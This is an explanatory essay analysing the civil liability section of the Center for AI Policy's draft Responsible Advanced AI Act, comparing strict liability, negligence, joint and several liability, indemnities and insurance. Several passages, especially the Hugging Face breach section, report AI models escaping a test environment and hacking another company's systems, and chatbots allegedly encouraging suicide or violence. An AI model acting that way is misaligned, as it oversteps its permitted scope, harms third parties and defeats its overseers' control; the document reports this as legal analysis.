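# Civil liability in the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act

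## The bill and the tort law it would change

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) is a draft United States federal law on the safety of advanced AI. Section 14 would make AI developers pay for harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. Injured people could sue under the act, collect the whole award from any one liable party, and in some cases receive punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls these rules "very complete and aggressive as written" but allows that this could be wise.

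The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI, wrote the bill. It is model legislation, a complete draft that an outside group offers to legislators to adopt or adapt, and it has no legal force. CAIP first posted it on 11 March 2024 on a page titled *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which matched the bill to "Line of Effort 4" of an Action Plan by the company Gladstone AI. CAIP praised the plan without endorsing every suggestion in it.

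The Center for AI Policy announced the bill on 9 April 2024. In the Center's *Release* (2024), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that "private AI companies lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". He used this to argue for federal monitoring and emergency intervention, but it is also a standard argument for civil liability, because the prospect of paying damages makes carelessness more expensive. The Center's *Model Legislation* (2024), published the same day, invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text and offered help in adapting it. The draft had no congressional sponsors at that point, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

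CAIP no longer operates. It published a revised bill in 2025 and ran out of money soon afterwards, according to Kraus in the group's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*. A former employee's retrospective, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, reports more than 400 meetings with congressional staff over two years and attributes the closure partly to hiring mistakes and partly to funders who preferred research to advocacy. The former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a legislative framework of this kind. RAAIA therefore has no organization to amend it or explain its clauses.

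### Tiers, permits and the reach of section 14

Liability is one part of a much larger scheme. The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into tiers by the danger they pose. According to Mowshowitz, a low-concern system is one with no capabilities likely to pose major security risks. Initially this tier would include any system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure how much computing goes into a model. The bill's safety requirements would not apply to developers of low-concern systems.

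A system at or above that threshold would start out as medium-concern unless it met the criteria for a higher tier. The medium tier is meant for a system with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability, such as the ability to speed up work on bioweapons or cyberattacks. Its developer would have to register the training plan in advance, test the system every month, and stop training if it reached 80% on any of a set of benchmarks. A high-concern system either has a dangerous capability already or is at or very near the frontier of AI development. The agency would have a year to define a further category of "extremely high-concern" systems.

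High-concern systems would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment to a given set of users. The permits bear on liability only through insurance, which the agency could make a condition of a permit. The agency would also score applicants partly on their plans for obtaining liability cover.

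The scope of section 14 is less clear from the published descriptions. Mowshowitz's outline applies the duty of care and strict liability to "AI developers" and mentions no tier. CAIP's press release describes liability measures "for non-compliance or misuse of AI systems", which sounds narrower. If the section covered only high-concern systems, it would affect a handful of frontier companies. If it covered every AI developer, it would also apply to small firms whose systems the rest of the bill leaves unrestricted, and for them it would be the most demanding provision in the act.

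### Liability without the bill

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever is legally responsible for the injury and recover compensation. In the United States it is mainly state law, so there are fifty closely related versions, and judges have made most of it by deciding cases. It applies to AI even without an AI statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that everyone, including AI companies, already owes a general duty of care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk.

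That duty belongs to the law of negligence, under which a claimant has to establish four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. For injury to people and property courts usually take this for granted; for purely financial or emotional harm the duty is much narrower.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell short of that care.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is close enough for the law to recognize.
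- **Damages.** The claimant suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for AI and describes it as the only kind of tort liability that now clearly applies to AI developers. Two other kinds might also apply.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products. A product can be defective because one item was made incorrectly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because it lacks a proper warning. Sellers are liable for manufacturing errors however careful they were, while the tests for design and warnings often come close to negligence. A person injured by an AI system can use product liability only if the system counts as a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless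 it came inside a physical object, and according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly settled the matter since. A federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but the parties agreed to settle that case along with four others, so it will produce no appeal ruling for later courts to follow. Even if courts clearly held that AI systems are products, product liability would not cover a company that uses a model only internally or one whose model weights are stolen, because neither has sold anything.

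The third kind is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In the textbook example, a contractor who sets off explosives must pay for the neighbor's cracked wall no matter how carefully the crew worked. Other examples are storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals. To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the harm might be very large.

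The precedents make that unlikely. Courts seldom add to the list, and they have generally declined to hold the maker or seller of a dangerous object strictly liable once the object has left its hands. In gun cases, courts have usually reasoned that the danger lies in improper use, not in the sale, and a court could say the same of a model that a company has released to the public. Ramakrishnan adds that the Third Restatement, a summary of American tort law that judges often rely on, excludes any activity in "common usage". The argument from rarity will weaken as more developers learn to build highly capable models.

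Section 14 would impose by statute the strict liability that courts have been slow to extend. Its effect would depend on how well an injured person can already recover damages under negligence law.

### What a victim has to prove today

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model without carefully checking how people might misuse it or adding effective safeguards. A stranger uses the model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and the worm ruins the equipment of a clinic that has never dealt with the stranger or the company. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a similar misuse case and consider it plausible that the developer is liable under existing law. The stranger is liable, but may be abroad, unidentified or penniless, so the clinic sues the developer.

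Damages are the easiest part to prove, because ruined equipment is property damage. If the worm had only drained the clinic's bank account, the claim might have failed, because negligence law compensates purely financial loss in only a few situations.

Breach is harder to prove. The clinic has to show what a careful developer would have done and that this one did less. It can point to industry practice, since courts treat a failure to follow accepted safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and to any safety statute the developer broke, which some courts treat as conclusive. RAAIA's permits would help here even without section 14, because training a high-concern system without one would be strong evidence of breach. The rest of the evidence, such as test results and internal warnings, is in the developer's files, and the clinic has to obtain it through litigation. Ramakrishnan calls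 this the proof-of-breach problem. Where a chatbot has urged a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan expects the family to find enough evidence to get before a jury, but with an expense and uncertainty that lower the value of any settlement and may deter some families from suing. The clinic is probably worse placed than such a family, because writing networking code on request is not outrageous on its face, and the clinic would have to explain why the model should have refused this particular request.

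The clinic must also prove causation. It must first find out that AI played a part, which victims of computer crime often have no way of knowing. It must then connect the worm to one company's model, although another firm may have modified that model before the stranger used it. Finally, it must show that the stranger could not have built or used the worm without the model, or would have failed if the model had had proper safeguards. The developer will probably reply that the stranger could have done the same with a rival's model or a patient search of the internet, and that reply is harder to rebut when the freely available alternatives are better.

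The claim is most likely to fail because someone else committed the crime. Courts ask whether the stranger's act was an intervening cause, one that breaks the legal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Modern courts tend to say it was only if the defendant could not have foreseen the act. AI developers have supplied much of the evidence of foreseeability themselves by publishing warnings about misuse, and they will struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen misuse similar to what they warned about. OpenAI stated in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, it reported that one of them had reached that point.

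Foreseeability is a flexible concept, though, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. A court can also end the case earlier by ruling that the developer owed no duty. Courts have held that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licenses, and some have protected gun manufacturers from suits over plainly foreseeable misuse. States differ sharply over guns, and the clinic might well win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

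A developer has fewer defenses when no criminal is involved. van der Merwe and colleagues also imagined a worm that a company's own researchers prompt a model to write during testing, and that escapes and spreads. Something similar has since happened. Ramakrishnan reports that an OpenAI model broke out of a contained test environment in 2026 and hacked another company's database. The victim of such an accident would still have to prove carelessness, but the developer could not argue that somebody else chose to do the harm.

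OpenAI is now making that argument in court. A woman suing the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the shooting replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

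Many more plaintiffs will soon face the same questions. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). To win on negligence, they will have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed a duty of care to people shot by someone else.

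## When a developer would be liable

A court applying section 14 would begin with the duty of care, which Mowshowitz says the section assigns to AI developers. With that duty set by statute, the court could no longer dismiss the clinic's claim over the AI-written worm by ruling that the developer owed the clinic no such duty, and would have to consider the harm.

A duty of care fits oddly with strict liability, under which being careful is no defense. The duty probably determines who is responsible for the harm, while strict liability means the victim doesn't have to prove anything about the developer's conduct. The drafters may also have meant to apply negligence in some cases and strict liability in the most serious. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, proposed a similar division two months after CAIP announced its bill. Its *Implementing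 the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) recommends strict liability for the most advanced systems and a presumption of negligence for those below them. Mowshowitz's summary fits the first reading better, since it presents strict liability as the general rule and bona fide error as an exception.

### How much harm, and what caused it

Neither Mowshowitz nor CAIP's announcement gives a minimum dollar figure or number of deaths for section 14 to apply. Mowshowitz summarizes the rule as strict liability "if harm ensues".

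Other bills show how much the figure matters. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, was concerned with models that could help cause at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks or other crimes, according to the law professor Gabriel Weil's *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). The Future of Life Institute's model bill, summarized in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A clinic with $100,000 of ruined equipment would fall far short of both dollar amounts. If the worm did the same damage to 10,000 clinics, the total would be $1 billion, and each clinic's claim would depend on whether the court counted harm per victim or per event.

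The victim must then prove that the developer caused the harm. Mowshowitz's outline lists no special rule on causation, and when a federal statute has none, courts normally require the same proof as in negligence cases. Strict liability would make part of that proof a little easier. In a negligence case, the clinic has to show that the damage would not have happened without the developer's carelessness, for example that better safeguards would have stopped the stranger. Under section 14, the clinic would only have to show that the stranger could not have done the damage without the model.

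The clinic would also not have to prove breach. It would still have to trace the worm to one company's model and answer the argument that the stranger's crime was an intervening cause. So in misuse cases, section 14 would remove a serious obstacle, but causation, the obstacle most likely to defeat the claim, would remain. The section would help victims much more when a model does damage without a human attacker.

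### Bona fide error and the excluded defenses

Mowshowitz reports one exception to strict liability, for "bona fide error", a term already used in American consumer-credit law. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act excuses a debt collector who proves that a violation was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. The Truth in Lending Act has a similar exception, and its examples include computer malfunctions and programming errors. If a court applied that meaning to section 14, a developer could describe almost any AI accident as a programming error and then try to show that its safety procedures were reasonable.

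That would bring fault back in, but the developer would bear the burden of proving that it was careful, using records it already holds. A company that had skipped a test or kept poor records would probably lose, but one that had done everything its competitors did might well win. The victim of an accident that nobody knew how to prevent would then get nothing, although strict liability exists to cover exactly that case. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, a bill introduced in January 2025, raises the same difficulty because it combines strict liability for injuries from AI with a defense for meeting a standard of care.

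Section 14, however, would bar developers from arguing in their defense that a model's misalignment was unforeseeable. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developer did not intend. Mowshowitz comments, half in jest, that a developer who does not foresee misalignment should be stopped right there.

A court would have to read the exception and the exclusion so that each had some effect. The most natural reading limits bona fide error to human slips, such as an engineer loading the wrong configuration file despite a sound checking procedure, and makes the developer liable whenever the model itself misbehaves. This is a little strange, because a company could avoid paying for its own staff's mistakes but not for behavior that no one could have predicted. But it fits the rest of the bill, which treats frontier models as posing threats "not yet fully understood".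 A drafter could avoid the puzzle by leaving out the exception. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) makes developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault and rules out any defense that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

The exclusion seems to cover only misalignment. If a model writes a worm because a criminal asked for one, it is arguably doing what its user wanted, so the developer could still argue that the crime was unforeseeable.

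Section 14 would also rule out the defense that a system was open source. Allowing that defense would reward companies for publishing their model weights, which is riskier than keeping them private. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points out that if companies are liable for stolen weights but free to publish them, some may publish to avoid liability for theft. A company might still reasonably feel that its responsibility ends at publication, because it cannot then see who uses the weights, withdraw them, or prevent others from removing the safeguards.

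The bill's permit rules look more favorable to open source. The Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* says that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to avoid disadvantaging them. Mowshowitz doubts that these provisions would help a high-concern model. The eight criteria for a deployment permit include being able to trace, monitor and shut down the system, and by Mowshowitz's count a model with public weights would fail five of them. If the agency refused permits on those grounds, the liability rule would matter mainly for open models in the lower tiers, provided that section 14 applies to them at all.

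### Strict liability or negligence

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) argued that private companies lack the right incentives and noted that leading developers had acknowledged the problem. When it published its revised bill, CAIP (2025) argued that it was unreasonable to stake the world's future on every frontier developer always behaving responsibly. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) explain in more detail in *Defense in Depth*, the Gladstone AI action plan, how racing one another pushes frontier companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. The plan drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including staff at these companies. It proposed a regulatory agency with the same name as the one in CAIP's bill, along with civil and criminal liability. It did not choose between negligence and strict liability, and the incentive argument supports either.

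Weil argues that strict liability is preferable because nobody yet knows how to make a frontier system reliably safe, so a company can follow every published standard and still cause a catastrophe. In a negligence suit, the victim would have to show that the company should have done more, which is extremely difficult if no one had thought of anything better at the time. Negligence law therefore gives a company little reason to invent new precautions. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it saves money by finding any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and courts don't have to define reasonable care. Weil and Arnold (2025) add that liability grows with the risk and lets developers choose their own precautions.

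Strict liability also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and still expects its model to cause $300 million in damage. It would owe nothing under negligence and could ignore that damage when deciding, but under strict liability it would release the model only if it expected revenue to exceed its other costs by more than $300 million. This incentive weakens once the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay, which is why Weil also wants punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

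Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to society, the developer can keep only $2 billion of that as profit, and the model will do $3 billion of harm that reasonable care cannot prevent. Releasing it would leave society $7 billion better off. A strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion by releasing the model and so would withhold it, while a developer liable only for negligence would owe nothing for the unpreventable harm and would release it. Weil answers the common objection that liability discourages innovation by arguing that a system worth more to society than it costs should be profitable to build. That holds only if the developer can charge for most of the system's value, and a company that gives its weights away can charge for very little of it.

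Negligence can cause the opposite problem. If the same model were worth only $2.5 billion to society, a careful developer would still release it for the $2 billion profit, and everyone else would be worse off. A high harm threshold would be a sensible compromise. Strict liability would then apply to disasters, where unpreventable harm is most likely to outweigh the benefits, but not to the everyday accidents that come with widespread, useful technology.

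Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove in negligence cases by having courts adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a model behaved much as a human criminal would, or clearly fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For models that go wrong by themselves, this would bring negligence quite close to strict liability, though the developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful. The clinic would gain less, because the model that wrote the worm was carrying out a user's request.

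Ramakrishnan also worries about tort liability in general, because developers who fear lawsuits may avoid investigating the risks of their own models or keep quiet about what they find. The public depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance. RAAIA's permits and monthly tests would provide some of those checks.

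Even some people who want AI regulated for safety reasons oppose strict liability. Some of them think it unfair to make a company pay regardless of the steps it took, when no one can guarantee how a model will behave. But if the company does not pay, the loss falls on a victim who had no say in building the model and made no money from it. A better objection is to the comparison with blasting. Explosives have injured many people and everyone accepts that they are dangerous, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Congress could impose strict liability without relying on the comparison, but legislators who doubt the danger would have little reason to do so.

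These opponents tend to favor a demanding duty of care that the developer must prove it met. Courts already judge expert evidence about chainsaw design and medical practice, so they could probably do the same for AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an EU directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. The problem Weil raises remains, because even a very demanding duty can require only the precautions that someone has thought of. In practice, though, section 14 would roughly amount to a reversed burden of proof if courts read "bona fide error" as they do in consumer-credit law.

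The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objects to any special rules for AI, arguing that the law should focus on the harm rather than the tool that caused it. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* gives the example of a job applicant rejected because of race, who suffers the same injury whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. The example works because discrimination law already gives that applicant a claim. It is less persuasive for the victim of an escaped model, who can show an injury but may have no practical way to prove that anyone was careless.

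The dispute over open weights is harder to settle. The libertarian magazine Reason complained in an article about SB 1047 that liability for modified copies of a model would demand "superhuman foresight" from developers. Weil accepts that the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development but thinks the risk justifies this, because a developer who cannot be confident that a model is incapable of enormous damage should restrict access to it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests softening strict liability with a safe harbor, which would protect developers who meet certain conditions, or applying strict liability only to the largest developers. Mowshowitz's outline of section 14 mentions neither option.

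### The Hugging Face breach

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

If RAAIA had been law, Hugging Face could have established most of the elements easily. OpenAI is an AI developer on any reading of section 14. Causation would have been easier to prove than in most computer crime cases, because there was no outside attacker to blame and OpenAI itself disclosed the breach. Hugging Face would not have had to prove that the test environment was badly designed.

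The defenses are less clear. OpenAI could not argue that it had no way of foreseeing the models' misalignment, but it might deny that they were misaligned. The models were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI could say that they had merely continued it in the wrong place. That argument seems weak, since no one at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company. The bona fide error defense is more promising. OpenAI could say that the breach resulted from an unintended flaw in the test environment, despite reasonable procedures. If a court limited the exception to human mistakes, it would have to decide whether the environment or the models' behavior was the main cause, and it may have been both. The permit file could help, because the agency would score applications for training permits partly on their plans to prevent a model from escaping. A company that had departed from its own plan would struggle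 to call the result a bona fide error.

The claim would most likely fail because the harm was too small. A breach of part of one company's infrastructure would mean costs for investigation, repairs and perhaps lost business. Those could run into the millions, but they are very unlikely to approach the thresholds of $500 million in SB 1047 or $1 billion in the Future of Life Institute's bill. Hugging Face would have a strong case if the threshold were low, but if it were as high as in those bills, it would have to sue in negligence and find evidence of carelessness in OpenAI's own records.

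## Who could sue, who would pay and how far contracts could shift the cost

According to Mowshowitz, Section 14 would create a private and a public right of action. The private right would let an injured person or company sue under the act. Congress has to grant such a right clearly, because federal courts rarely let individuals enforce a statute that doesn't provide for it. The public right would let the government sue, though Mowshowitz does not say which officials could do so.

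The clinic with $100,000 of ruined equipment has enough at stake to sue by itself. But if a worm costs two million people $50 each, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer, so the developer will pay for the $100 million in losses only if the victims can combine their claims or a public official sues. The model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) provides for both class actions and suits by the attorney general. It also gives victims a generous six years from the day they discover the injury to sue, which would help those who are slow to discover that AI was involved. If section 14 sets no deadline, the four-year default for newer federal statutes would apply.

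A government right to sue could also cover incidents in which nobody was hurt. Private claimants in federal court must show a real injury. If a model copies itself to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy before it does anything, no private person has a claim. The government could still sue if the act provided a remedy, such as a civil penalty.

Most successful claimants would receive compensatory damages, which cover losses such as repairs, medical bills and lost income. A victim who lost only money could recover damages only if the act defined harm broadly enough to include that loss.

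Mowshowitz lists punitive damages as "potential" and gives no conditions for them. Under ordinary tort law, most states allow them only where the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. If section 14 follows that rule, a victim could win compensation without proving anything about the developer's conduct, but would have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, for example by showing that executives read a warning and ignored it. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards that exceed compensatory damages by more than a single-digit multiple.

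### When several companies share the blame

Joint and several liability would help the clinic even though only one AI company is involved. A jury might reasonably put 80% of the blame for the clinic's $100,000 loss on the stranger who asked for the worm. If each wrongdoer owes only its own share, and the stranger is abroad or penniless, the developer pays $20,000 and the clinic loses the other $80,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes the full $100,000. Many states have abolished or restricted this rule since the 1980s, so a federal version would change the result in much of the country.

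The rule matters more when several companies are at fault and some of them are poor. Suppose a developer trains a model, a second company modifies it, a third deploys it to the public, and the model then causes $10 billion in damage.

| | Share of blame | Assets | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
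| Modifier | 30% | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Deployer | 10% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| **Victims collect** | | | **$5.5 billion** | **$10 billion** |

The victims gain $4.5 billion, all of it from the deployer, the company least to blame. The usual defense of joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the loss when a wrongdoer cannot pay, and a company that was 10% responsible has a weaker claim to escape it than people who were not responsible at all. That seems right, but the deployer still pays more than five times its share. Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants above a certain share of the blame, often 50%. Here that would protect the deployer but leave the victims with $5.5 billion again, because the only company above that threshold has already run out of money.

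Under the rule, a rich deployer might have to pay for a poor developer's mistakes, so it would have good reason to check the developer's safety record and ask for proof of insurance. It might also refuse to deal with small developers, which would favor companies large enough to build and deploy their own models.

The last column of the table assumes that the deployer has a right of contribution, which lets a defendant that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. The victims would probably sue the deployer for the whole $10 billion, because it is the only company that can pay that much. The deployer would then recover $4 billion from the developer and $0.5 billion from the modifier. Without contribution, the deployer would bear the full $10 billion, and the developer could keep its $4 billion even though it was mostly to blame.

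Mowshowitz's outline does not mention contribution. The omission could matter, because the Supreme Court refused in 1981 to let antitrust defendants claim contribution when the statute did not provide for it. A court might treat section 14 the same way if its text does not provide for contribution either. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids this problem by expressly allowing contribution among frontier developers.

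A larger uncertainty is whether section 14 would bind the deployer at all. Mowshowitz mentions only "AI developers". A company that modified the model probably counts as one, but a company that merely offers somebody else's model to customers may not. CAIP matched its bill to the action plan by Harris and colleagues, who wanted the law to settle culpability "across all levels of the AI supply chain", which suggests a wider reading. Under a later Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

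If section 14 doesn't cover the deployer, joint and several liability wouldn't increase what the victims recover in this example. The developer and the modifier would each owe the whole $10 billion, but they have only $4.5 billion between them. To recover from the deployer, the victims would have to sue under state law and prove that it was careless, and in many states they would get only $1 billion from it. Their total would then be $5.5 billion, the same as if each company owed only its share. The Future of Life Institute's bill deliberately allows this result by exempting deployers, infrastructure providers, universities and end users. The exemption protects a hospital that buys an AI system, but it also means that victims can't recover under it from some of the defendants most able to pay.

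Even with the deployer included, victims can collect no more than the companies' combined assets. If the damage were $100 billion and each company owed only its share, victims would collect $14.5 billion. Joint and several liability would raise that to $24.5 billion, which is everything the three companies own, and would leave about three quarters of the damage uncompensated.

### Indemnities and waivers

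Companies can rearrange much of this by contract. They use two kinds of clause, and the two have very different effects on victims.

Contracts can sometimes limit the duty of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues explained in Lawfare, but a waiver stops only the person who signs it from suing. A hospital might agree, as a condition of using a model, never to sue the developer. If the model wrecked its records system, the hospital would have no claim, but its patients would keep theirs because they signed nothing.

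Under an indemnity clause, a victim can still sue the developer and collect in full, and the developer then recovers the money from the company that promised to cover it. Victims lose nothing directly, but the developer may stop caring how large the damages are.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $30 million safeguard would halve that chance and save the developer $50 million in expected damages, so the developer buys it. Now suppose a rich deployer has promised to cover all the developer's losses. The safeguard then saves the developer nothing, so the developer has no direct reason to buy it. But if the deployer has only $5 million, the developer would still have to pay nearly the whole $10 billion itself, and the safeguard would still save it almost $50 million in expected damages.

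An indemnity weakens a developer's incentives most when the deployer giving it can afford to pay. A rich deployer that understood the risk would charge the developer for taking it on, and would charge less if the developer added a safeguard, which would restore the developer's reason to buy one. This pricing works badly in AI because the test results that reveal the risk are mostly in the developer's files. It also fails when a few developers have such strong products that customers must accept whatever terms they offer.

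Five months before CAIP announced its bill, Arnold (2023) recommended in a statement to the Senate that Congress consider joint and several liability and some limits on powerful developers' use of indemnification. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use business contracts to push liability onto their customers. It would void any contract that forces another party to indemnify a frontier developer, and would also ban liability waivers and forced arbitration.

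CAIP's announcement and Mowshowitz's outline mention no rule in section 14 on indemnities or liability waivers. If there is none, ordinary contract law would apply. Courts generally enforce indemnities between businesses but are less willing to enforce waivers signed by consumers, especially for physical injury. A developer could then be strictly liable to every victim and still pass most of the cost to a business customer.

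Weil and Arnold would leave more to contract. In their 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, they argue that companies should have wide latitude to waive and allocate liability between themselves, except for harm to third parties. Two companies can put a price on a risk to themselves when they bargain, and they may know better than a legislature which of them can prevent the harm more cheaply. Third parties have no part in that bargain, and Weil argues in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the price of an AI product does not reflect the danger it poses to them.

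The exception covers most of the harm RAAIA addresses, since the victims of a catastrophe would mainly be strangers. But a complete ban on indemnities for harm to strangers would go too far. In the $10 billion example, if each company owed only its share, a promise by the deployer to cover the developer would add $2 billion to what the victims could collect. Liability insurance is also a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, so a carelessly worded ban could void the policies that RAAIA's permit rules might require. A better rule would let developers obtain indemnities from insurers, and from other companies that could both pay and examine the model, but keep the developer liable to the victim in every case.

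### Harm larger than the developer can pay

A developer that could not pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof. If the developer in the safeguard example had $4 billion instead of $20 billion, it could lose at most $4 billion. Halving a 1% chance of that loss would be worth $20 million to the developer, so it would not spend $30 million on the safeguard, even though the safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm. Strict liability does not solve this problem, and neither does joint and several liability unless a richer company is also liable.

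Compulsory insurance can help. Suppose the developer must buy a policy for the $6 billion it could not pay itself. An insurer that covered only its expected cost would charge $60 million, or $30 million once the safeguard was in place. The safeguard would then save the developer $30 million on its premium and $20 million on its own expected losses, so the developer would buy it after all. The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because the policy protects victims and the developer would lose its $4 billion either way.

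RAAIA's insurance requirement, in section 8(e)(4), could apply only to the high-concern systems that need permits. Mowshowitz welcomes it ("Yes, please") but reports no minimum amount of cover. Weil would tie the amount to how dangerous a model's capabilities are, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). That seems sensible for RAAIA, which already sorts systems by danger.

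Weil and Arnold warned California's working group that insurance without liability would probably not make companies bear the costs they cause. A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so if the victim of an AI accident cannot win a negligence case, the insurer has little to pay and little reason to demand better safeguards. RAAIA would at least combine insurance with liability.

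The harder problem is finding an insurer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks and writing standard exclusions for them. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers lack the data to set prices, such as how often AI systems cause losses and how large those losses are. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents to supply some of that data. A database would help insurers price cover for common accidents, but past data cannot reveal the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened. If nobody would sell the cover, an agency that required it would in effect ban the model. Some supporters of the bill might accept that, but Congress should make that decision openly.

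CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a layered federal scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under that act, each reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator in the country must contribute to a shared fund, up to a fixed amount for each reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any costs beyond it.

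In Lawfare, Ben Gil Friedman has proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called shared residual liability. Frontier AI companies would be jointly liable for any catastrophic damages that exceeded what the responsible company could pay. He modeled it on state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers. His proposal goes well beyond joint and several liability, because a company would have to pay for a disaster it played no part in.

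Friedman hopes that the threat would make frontier companies care about one another's safety. In the running example, suppose the developer has $4 billion and no insurance, and four rivals would split the remaining $6 billion. The safeguard would then reduce the rivals' expected payments by a total of $30 million. That saving and the developer's own $20 million together exceed the cost of the safeguard, so the rivals would gain by pressing the developer to adopt it or by paying for part of it. But no single rival would save more than $7.5 million, so they would need an organization to act together. Friedman also sees the scheme as a response to the race between AI companies and to regulation that cannot keep pace with the technology. A company that had to pay for its rivals' accidents would have a reason to want the whole industry to be careful, and could press for new standards before a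 regulator wrote them.

The idea is clever but has difficulties. Careful companies would subsidize reckless ones. A reckless company would still lose no more than its own assets, so the scheme would work only if its rivals could influence it. Rivals that agreed to slow down or withhold a product might also break antitrust law, unless Congress exempted them. And a disaster large enough to bankrupt one AI company would probably drive investors away from the others just when they had to pay. Mowshowitz's outline includes no such scheme, though the new agency could provide part of what it needs by sharing safety information between companies.

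Some harms would exceed the resources of the whole industry. In Noema magazine, Weil imagines an AI system that kills one million people. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $13 million when weighing regulations, which would put the loss at $13 trillion. The company responsible would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so it would have no financial reason to care whether its system killed one million people or ten million. Nobody could sue if a catastrophe destroyed the courts.

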